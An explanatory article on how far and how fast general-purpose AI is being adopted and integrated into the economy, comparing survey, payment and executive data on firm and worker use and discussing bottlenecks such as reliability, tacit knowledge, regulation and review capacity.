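# When general AI will be integrated into the economy: forecasts of mass deployment and signs of generality

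## What does it mean for general AI to be integrated into the economy?

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many different tasks without rebuilding it for each. ChatGPT, the best-known example, drafts letters, writes computer programs and explains balance sheets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the term in much the same sense. Integration into the economy means that such systems do a regular part of firms' work, and that firms have organised the work around them. Estimates of when most industries will reach that point range from a few years to several decades from now.

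Some of that spread comes from forecasters dating different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give the hypothetical example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Both forecasters may be right, because the researcher is dating a capability and the economist is dating its consequences. The study places one stage, deployment, between the two. Dividing deployment into three steps gives five dates in all: when a system can do a task in a test, when its developer releases it, when firms first use it, when it does a regular share of the work, and when output or employment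 changes.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite in the RAND study, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires deployment as well as capability, but elsewhere they list the same gap as an effect of how the survey worded its questions. The 69-year gap is therefore a poor measure of either the time deployment takes or the effect of the wording.

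### Five dates in one accounts department

A mid-sized wholesaler might have ten people in its accounts department. They record invoices, match payments to bank statements and close the books each month, which means checking and adjusting the accounts until the month's figures are final.

There is no single date when AI became able to do this work. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), a software vendor's own test, gives each AI model the same 101 accounting tasks, company books and tools. In April 2026 the trade outlet ERP News reported that models in the test classified transactions and wrote journal entries with over 90% accuracy, but did far worse at complex workflows such as the month-end close. In the vendor's more recent table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2% overall and GPT-6 Luna scored 66.3%.

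A vendor has an interest in results like these, and AI does worse on tests built on longer jobs. *Finch* (2025) assembled 172 finance and accounting workflows from real firms' emails and spreadsheet histories, and GPT 5.1 Pro, a model now about a year old, passed 38.4% of them. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents (systems that carry out a job of many steps on their own) to build whole finance spreadsheets. Even the strongest fell short of basic professional standards, and performance dropped sharply once a job chained together more than a few calculations. The wholesaler's invoice coding has therefore probably passed its capability date, but its month-end close may not have.

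Release usually comes next, though a developer may hold a capable system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Even a released model is of limited use to the wholesaler until somebody builds it into accounting software. MIT Sloan describes one such product, which classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies in the books. Two researchers, Choi and Xie, studied it in the field.

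First use can mean only that one clerk has tried the software. Choi and Xie also surveyed 277 accountants. According to a summary by Trullion, another vendor, fewer than 10% of them had never tried AI, but only about 10% had made it part of their daily routine. If the sample is representative, nearly all accountants had tried AI, but only a small minority used it regularly in their work.

For the wholesaler, regular work would mean that the software posts routine invoices every night, staff handle only the exceptions, someone has the authority to overrule the software, and the auditor accepts its log as a record. The measured changes are modest so far. MIT Sloan reports that accountants with the software moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to other tasks, or about 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Those firms chose to buy the software, so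 they may already have been better run.

Output or employment then changes, but the direction is hard to predict. The wholesaler might need only eight of its ten accounts staff, or it might keep all ten and handle twice the business. For the spreadsheet, BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites the Planet Money podcast's count of 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and 600,000 more accountants. These figures do not prove that the spreadsheet caused either change, but looking only at clerks would miss the larger one. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* also finds that as office software more broadly raised the skills that support jobs required, employment in those jobs fell, while wages rose for the college-educated women who held them.

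The dates may come in a different order. Clerks may start using a chatbot for reconciliations before it can do them well. A finance director who expects the software to improve may leave a vacancy unfilled before it does.

### Adoption, intensity and integration

Adoption is any use of AI by a person or firm within a stated period. Even slight use counts, and small changes in a survey's wording can change the measured rate. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any business function.

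Intensity of use is how much of their work people do with AI, usually measured as a share of working hours. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), shows how far intensity can lag behind adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images), but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Averaged over everyone, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures are dated, but the distinction between adoption and intensity still applies.

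Integration requires a firm to change how it operates, so intensive use by individual workers is not enough. A clerk may paste invoices into a chatbot for six hours a day, but the practice ends if she leaves. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that adoption matters economically only once firms have embedded AI in their workflows, governance, training, audit and infrastructure.

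Castellacci's example is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which in 2025 applied a commercially available AI assistant from the software company SAP to its own records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documents. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. The case comes from a World Economic Forum collection, and firms tend not to submit their failures. KPMG's work was deciding which documents to give the assistant, not training a new model. Competitors can buy the same assistant but don't have those documents. Economists call it co-invention when a firm devises a new use for a technology it did not create, as KPMG did here.

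Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it there. A wholesaler's clerks, for example, may have high exposure before their employer buys any AI.

### Generality and general purpose technologies

Generality is the range of tasks that a system does well, including tasks that nobody specially prepared it for. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have made a translation program almost trivial to build. Systems higher on the ladder can still be much better at some tasks than others. Bengio and colleagues call present capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level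 science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. Formal definitions and tests of generality vary, but this rough definition is enough to distinguish generality from wide use.

The spreadsheet shows why generality and widespread use need to be kept separate. Hospitals, farms and banks all use spreadsheets, but the versatility comes mostly from the people who turn each new problem into rows, columns and formulas. The program then does the arithmetic. It cannot work out from a supplier's contract which payments are late unless a person has already extracted the dates. A general-purpose AI system might manage the whole job from one request and still go unused because the wholesaler's security rules forbid uploading contracts. Those rules would not make the system any less general. We can therefore infer little about a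 system's generality from its number of users, or about how many firms will use it from a test of its range.

Economists use the term "general purpose technology" to describe a technology's role in the economy, not the range of tasks it can do by itself. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines such a technology by three properties: many industries use it as an input, it has the potential to keep improving, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Its examples include the steam engine and the electric motor. An electric motor only turns a shaft, so it isn't general in the AI sense, but it meets the economists' definition because other people invented machines that use it.

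Whether AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology is not fully settled. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states that it meets all three conditions because its applications extend across nearly every sector, it keeps improving, and it enables inventions in medicine, finance and elsewhere. This is good evidence that AI has wide reach, but weaker evidence that it has already become an ordinary input in those sectors. Castellacci cites a 2024 argument by Bresnahan himself that the bottleneck is co-invention, not the technology. If he is right, AI's status depends on what thousands of user firms devise.

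If a more general system needs less preparation for each new task, each firm should have less to invent before using it, which is one reason forecasters of fast integration care so much about generality. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that generality will also reduce the work of building finished products. They point to the software that recommends posts on social media, where the machine learning has grown steadily more general but engineers still write on the order of a million lines of code around it. How much adaptation a more general system still needs is an empirical question, and it may well differ between a translation service and a hospital.

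### The diffusion gap and the choice of threshold

In *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The gap includes the time needed to release the AI, spread it through society, clear regulatory hurdles, and train it for particular uses. Alexander gives even odds that the gap will last less than ten years. He thinks it could be short because AI that capable could do the IT department's job of installing it, and long mainly because of regulation. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took roughly 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most.

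The definition usefully specifies when the gap starts and ends, though the day on which AI "could" do 90% of jobs will be hard to observe. It also leaves out earlier changes. Firms are already reorganizing work around weaker systems, and if they continue, the gap might be short but follow a long period of adjustment that the definition does not count.

"Mass-deployment period" is an even looser term. It is a working name for the years in which integration spreads from a minority of work to most industries, with no agreed threshold for its beginning or end. Even "half the economy" would be an ambiguous threshold, because it could mean half of firms, half of workers or half of working hours.

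Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers, who each work 40 hours a week. Ten large firms employ 64 people each, and ninety small ones employ four each. By year 2, all the large firms use AI, and 500 of their 640 staff work with it for four hours a week. Small firms adopt it more slowly, and users gradually use it for more tasks.

| Year | Firms using AI | Workers using AI | Weekly hours with AI, per user | Share of all working hours |
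|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 10 | 15% |
| 12 | 70% | 80% | 25 | 50% |

In the table's hypothetical economy, AI reaches half of workers in year 2, half of firms in year 5 and half of working hours in year 12. Two forecasters could agree on every number in the table and still publish dates ten years apart if one counted workers and the other counted working hours. AI reaches half of workers before half of firms in this economy because large firms employ most people. In real economies, employees also often start using AI without waiting for their employer. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that firm adoption trails use by workers, as it did with electricity and the personal computer.

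Working hours seem the most demanding of the three measures, but measured intensity can fall even as integration deepens. Once the wholesaler's software posts invoices overnight unsupervised, the hours that clerks used to spend on invoices with AI drop out of the count. Alexander's threshold avoids this problem by counting the jobs AI does, but it requires deciding when AI is doing a job and when it is helping with one.

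Measures of how quickly AI has spread also depend on the starting date. *AI as Normal Technology* reports a comparison in which generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* places adoption by 39 to 45% of adults at "years five and six". That fits a count from February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that the paper treats as the first usable product. If the count began at the paper's breakthrough date, November 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared, the same spread would have taken nearly twelve years.

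## How far has AI spread, and why do the counts differ?

In mid-2026 about one American firm in five was using AI, about two workers in five used generative AI for their jobs in a given week, and AI assisted with roughly 6% of all working hours. Other counts from the same year range from just over half of businesses to nearly nine in ten organisations. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure firms, workers, hours or payments in different populations, but a few conflict.

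### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to a different group of 200,000 every two weeks. Only about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose almost at once to about 18%, which it could do without any change in what firms did. In the Bureau's test interviews, some owners had answered no to the old question because they did not think of their business as producing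 goods or services. Others had answered no but used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these interviews and defends the new wording because so much American work happens in back offices. The change also ended the old series, so there is no continuous measure from 2023 to today.

The new wording raised measured adoption most, in relative terms, in manufacturing. Allen calculates a rise of 159% there, compared with 47% in professional services. That would make sense if many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line.

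The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate under the new question stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. WeWork's analysis of Census Bureau data, which appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses*, gives 21.7% for July 2026, up from 17.7% in January. Firms had predicted similar levels. According to TechInformed, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that more than 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI half a year later, and slightly above 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

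AI use varies widely by firm size and industry. In the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer. Nearly 40% of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used it, but only about 14% in retail did. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

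A firm can also answer yes to the Bureau's question while using AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, draws on a longer questionnaire that covered 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and human resources. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

### Workers and their hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers directly. Their Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, with 5,000 to 6,000 responses each time. Its basic question, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" According to Allen, 41% of workers said yes in November 2025. The question sets no time limit, so a worker who tried a chatbot once in the spring might count. Only 35% had used generative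 AI in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily.

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has more recent figures. The share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Workers estimated it saved them 2.2% of their hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

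FRED Blog's figures suggest that about three-quarters of the growth in AI-assisted work hours between 2024 and 2026 came from additional users. The rest came from heavier use by each user, which is the change the blog emphasizes in its conclusion. Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives about 14.5% of each user's hours in 2024 and 16% in 2026. These estimates assume that users work about as many hours as everyone else.

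The hours are estimated from broad answers. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain the calculation in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. Users say whether they used generative AI on one, several or all of their workdays, and whether they actively used it on those days for under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. Someone who works five eight-hour days and answers "every workday" and "one to four hours" may have used it for 5 to 20 hours. The economists take the midpoint, 12.5 hours, or 31% of that person's working week. In an earlier paper they instead published a range, from 1% to 5% of all working hours in late 2024. A range probably gives a fairer idea of how precise such figures are.

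AI has spread to most occupations, but in many of them only a minority of workers use it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% do at least half use it.

Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes Gallup's poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026. Half of them had used AI in their jobs at some point in the year, and 28% used it daily or weekly. Gallup found a larger share who had ever used AI at work than the Real-Time Population Survey had a few months earlier, but a smaller share who used it regularly.

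### What nearly 6,000 executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers, who can often see plans and budgets that other employees cannot. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The researchers counted seven kinds of technology as AI, including robotics and data processing with machine learning, so a firm could qualify without using a chatbot. The most common use was text generation with large language models, at 41% of firms, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the study.

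More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours, and 28% did not use it at all. That average covers only the executives' own use, though people often quote it as if it described firms or workers in general. Executives may spend more of their day in meetings and less of it drafting than their employees do.

More than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The average productivity gain so far was 0.29%. Executives may miss small gains, and sales per employee can change for many other reasons, but most executives would find it hard to miss a large change in how many people they employ.

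The same executives expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives, four countries | American employees |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Output | +0.8% | not reported here |
| Employment | −0.7% | +0.5% |

A 0.7% cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3%, while those in Germany and Australia expected 0.9%. @IT reports that 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity, so the 1.4% average gain comes entirely from the other 40%, who must expect about 3.5% on average. Three-quarters of executives expect their firms to be using AI by 2028.

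Executives and employees disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are best placed to judge their own firms. They may be right about hiring plans, but executives' forecasts of what AI will do have been no better tested than their employees' forecasts.

### Payments, and surveys of large companies

The payments company Ramp measures AI adoption from the transactions of more than 85,000 American businesses on its platform, rather than from a survey. It counts a business as an adopter if it pays for AI models, subscriptions or metered use in a given month. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 56.8% for October 2026.

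The September figure covers more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put adoption at 50.4% in March, when the Census rate was 18.9%. Firms that sign up for a newer financial platform may well be quicker to buy other software too.

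Payment records also miss some use. FRED Blog notes that they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, so a wholesaler whose accounting package codes invoices with AI would not appear. They do include businesses still paying for chatbot subscriptions they forgot to cancel. In its payment data on small businesses, JPMorganChase separately counts those paying for AI now and those that have ever paid, a total that cannot fall when customers cancel.

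In October the median AI-buying firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, more than 600 times as much. That top 1% accounts for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. An adoption rate gives the median firm the same weight as a firm in the top 1%.

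The consultancy McKinsey has the highest of the well-known figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. The survey drew 1,719 responses in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), and 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Fewer than 1% of American firms have even 250 employees, so the survey is informative about large companies but of little use for estimating adoption at the typical firm.

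The survey's findings on depth are more useful than its headline. 44% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27%. Among smaller ones, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling, so it could mean anything from adding a second department to covering the whole company.

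The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and taxes stayed at about 37%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Both findings can be accurate if people spend the time they save on work that doesn't increase earnings, or if licences and usage fees offset the gain. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs were already limiting their use of AI.

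The survey also gives a reason to discount managers' expectations about jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. This year 39% expect a reduction.

An unusual sample can make small firms look as advanced as large ones. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of Goldman Sachs' training programme for small businesses, 86% of whom had adopted AI. That is several times the Census rate for firms of similar size. Owners who apply for a business course are probably more ambitious than average, and those who answer its survey may be more enthusiastic still. The survey also tried to measure integration directly, which is rare. Only 15% of the owners said they had fully integrated AI into their core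 operations.

### British counts

British figures differ about as widely. Technopolis Group reports that 16% of the 3,500 businesses surveyed for the government between February and May 2025 used at least one AI technology. The British Chambers of Commerce put the figure at 35% the same year. Its next survey found 54%, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). About 94% of the Chambers' respondents were small or medium-sized, so a surplus of large companies cannot explain why its figures are higher than the government's. Yotzov and colleagues found that 71% of British firms used AI.

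The government has since repeated its survey in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026 and was published in October. Official surveys like this can reach firms that would never volunteer for an online poll, but their answers are half a year old or more by publication.

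The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a separate and more frequent business survey. The share of firms using at least one AI technology almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, The Next Web reports. The ONS found that the average number of AI technologies per business hardly changed over that time, though this average presumably covers only businesses that used any. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 15% said more than half of their staff used AI in their daily work.

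### Why the counts differ

The main counts look like this side by side:

| Source | What it counts | What qualifies | Period | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | American firms with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | July 2026 | 21.7% |
| Bick and colleagues | American workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for work in the last week | April–June 2026 | 39.2% |
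| Bick and colleagues | Those workers' hours | Estimated time spent using generative AI | April–June 2026 | 6.3% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Any of seven AI technologies | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| Ramp | American businesses on Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents in 97 countries | Employer regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

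An invented example shows how much of this spread can arise without any mistakes. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 200 each, for a total of 2,450 workers. Twelve of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI. In those firms, 40% of workers use it, for 5% of their hours.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 20 of 100 | 20% |
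| Workers employed at those firms | 1,660 of 2,450 | 68% |
| Workers using AI | 664 of 2,450 | 27% |
| Working hours with AI | 5% of the 27% | 1.4% |

In this example, 68% of workers are at firms using AI, but workers use AI for 1.4% of their hours. A researcher who interviewed all ten large firms and ten typical small ones would estimate that about 47% of firms use AI, unless she corrected for having interviewed so many large firms. If half of the 20 AI-using firms used it only for office work, the Census Bureau's old question would have put the share of firms using AI at 10% instead of 20%.

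Allen compares the Census rate of 18% in late 2025 with the 78% reported by executives in the American part of the Yotzov study. The 78% is a share of employment, not of firms, and Allen thinks the mix of firms probably accounts for much of the gap. The Census working paper helps check this because it reports the Bureau's result both as 18% of firms and as 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

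Most of the remaining difference must come from the questions and the people who answer them. Counting only large language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI, and that Census respondents, used to the old question, may still think only serious use counts. It is hard to say how much each of these matters, but reweighting alone cannot make the two surveys' results match.

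The surveys of firms and workers conflict too. In the Census working paper, firms where workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey at about the same time, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Both could be correct only if nearly every worker at those firms used it, which is very unlikely. The workers' survey includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out, but they would have to use AI at remarkably high rates to make up the difference. More likely, the Census figure is too low because some managers don't know what their staff are using, or the workers' figure is too high because people who answer online surveys use AI more than other people do.

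### The apparent plateau of late 2025

In November 2025 several of these series seemed to show that adoption had stalled. The Economist set out the evidence in an article that Mint also published, as *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. The magazine weighted the Census results by employment and estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. The fall was sharpest at firms with more than 250 employees. Gizmodo also reported the decline at large companies.

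Other sources supported The Economist. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 46% of Americans used generative AI at work in June 2025, but only 37% did in September. In Bick and colleagues' survey, daily use at work was 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Ramp's measure of adoption rose to 40% early in the year and then levelled off. The Economist acknowledged that technologies often spread in fits and starts, but suggested that firms might have tried AI and found the returns disappointing.

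Later readings mostly rose. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put adoption at 44.8% in October 2025. The rate reached 46.6% in December, after the largest monthly rise since April, and passed 50% in March 2026. In the Real-Time Population Survey, work use grew more strongly in the quarter to November 2025 than in any other quarter since the survey began asking about it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows the same small dip and recovery in reported time savings, which fell from 1.81% of working hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.75% in the third, then rose to 2.00% in the fourth and 2.16% in early 2026.

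The Census decline is harder to interpret because the Bureau changed its question in the same month, so nobody can know whether the old series would have recovered. Allen's average of four successive rounds of that series grew 68% over the year to September 2025, with a slowdown from the second quarter. Growth in adoption probably slowed in mid-2025, but the later figures do not support the idea that firms were giving up on AI.

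The choice of months made the stall look worse. Daily use at work barely moved between August 2024 and August 2025, but Allen's figures from the same survey imply that it grew by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, from about 9% to 12%. Hartley's nine-point fall is also hard to take literally, because it would mean that about one in five users stopped within three months while Ramp's customers kept paying.

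Sampling noise is easiest to see in small groups. For workers in the life, physical and social sciences, Bick and colleagues estimate the share of hours assisted by generative AI at 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 6.1% in the fourth, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. Scientists probably did use AI more over that year, but they are unlikely to have doubled their use twice in six months and then cut it by a fifth. If the group had 50 respondents who each worked 40 hours, one person going from no use to 20 hours a week would raise the group's figure by a percentage point, so six more heavy users in the sample could produce most of the jump from 6.1% to 12.7%. National figures rest on thousands of answers and move much less, but a change of a point or two in one quarter may still be noise.

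In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, economist Ara Kharazian suggests that the number of businesses paying for AI is nearing the top of its S-curve, where most likely customers have already bought and growth levels off. Adoption rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026 and 0.6 in September. It then rose by 1 point in October, slightly more than in October 2025, when the last supposed plateau was ending. Kharazian expects further growth to come from heavier use by existing customers, which the adoption rate does not measure.

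## What sets the speed of adoption?

A firm can buy access to a capable AI system in an afternoon. Making the system a regular part of its work takes longer, because somebody has to find out how often it fails, give it the firm's records, decide who answers for its mistakes and change the jobs around it. Regulators, prices, the supply of chips and AI developers can also add delay. Forecasters who expect decades of gradual adoption think most of these obstacles will persist as AI improves, while those who expect adoption within a few years think sufficiently capable AI will remove many of them.

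### Reliability and the cost of checking

A system that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long jobs. Suppose the wholesaler's month-end close has 20 steps, each dependent on the one before. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, an AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the close correctly only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster and a good agent notices some of its own.

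The best systems still fall short on whole jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. None met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in its *Publications*.

An unreliable system can still be worth using if people can check its work cheaply. Andre Infante, a software engineer, illustrates this with a hypothetical translation firm. Translating a 5,000-sentence book takes a human 300 hours and costs $18,000. Checking a machine's translation takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, plus the cost of redoing whatever is wrong. Each bad sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business. The machine costs almost nothing. The table uses his numbers and assumes that redoing a wrong sentence costs as much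 as having a human translate it in the first place.

| Sentences the machine gets right | Human alone | Machine, checked by a human | Machine, unchecked | Human hours in the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 | 0 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 97% saves the firm only another 21 hours per book. At about 97.4%, it becomes cheaper to stop checking, which eliminates the remaining hours all at once. Infante cautions that real tasks vary in difficulty, which would make the drop more gradual. Still, modest savings today are weak evidence about how close a job is to full automation.

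Greater liability for errors raises the accuracy a machine must reach before a firm stops checking its work. If a bad sentence cost $500 instead of $50, as it might in a medical leaflet, the firm would keep its checkers until the machine got about 99.8% of sentences right. Driving is an extreme case. Infante notes that Waymo, the self-driving car company, took about 15 years after its first demonstration drives to remove the safety monitor from its cars.

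### Unwritten knowledge, rules and resistance

Much of what a new employee learns isn't in any document. A wholesaler's senior clerk might know that one supplier always bills twice in December and credits the second invoice in January. Without being told this, an AI system with access to every file would either flag the duplicate each year or pay it. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, quotes them as saying that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". Firms also keep some written information from AI to protect trade secrets or customers' privacy.

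Good results in a developer's own tests may therefore not carry over to a workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an older tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Regulation can delay the adoption of a system that already works. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander attributes to regulation almost all of his probability that the diffusion gap will exceed ten years. He also thinks its effect is limited, because even Waymo has faced a regulatory delay of only about five years, and many office jobs need no government approval. Success in those jobs would then give regulators evidence about the jobs that do need approval. That seems plausible for accounts departments but less so for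 medicine or law, because a good record in invoice processing would persuade few people that a system is ready for those fields.

Customers and employees can resist too. Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* reports Goldman Sachs' view that agents which book travel or shop will need people to trust them with passwords and payment cards. Some employers have tried to overrule resistance among their staff. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not take up its AI tools. It is harder for a firm to make employees explain what they know to an AI tool than to make them use it.

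### The bottleneck formula

Even a perfectly reliable system speeds up only the part of the work that it does. If AI accelerates a share *s* of the work, and that share goes *k* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI can do 60 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 don't change. The project then takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 hours. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

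| Share of work accelerated | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI does its share of the work ten times faster, further speed adds little. Most of the remaining gain comes from having AI do more of the work, so a more general system could matter more to a firm than a faster one.

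The formula holds only if the rest of the work takes as long as before, which often isn't the case. If checking the AI's output adds 20% to the other 40 hours, the project takes 54 hours and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.9. Firms can also shorten the rest of the work, for example by dropping an approval that no longer serves a purpose, and reorganisation consists largely of such changes.

### Two tests on software

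Programmers took up AI early, and their tools record what they do, so software offers some of the best evidence on bottlenecks. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues. It did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

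The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached that level in the tenth month. Some of the rise reflects changes that affected everybody, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the size of the effect remains much less certain than its direction.

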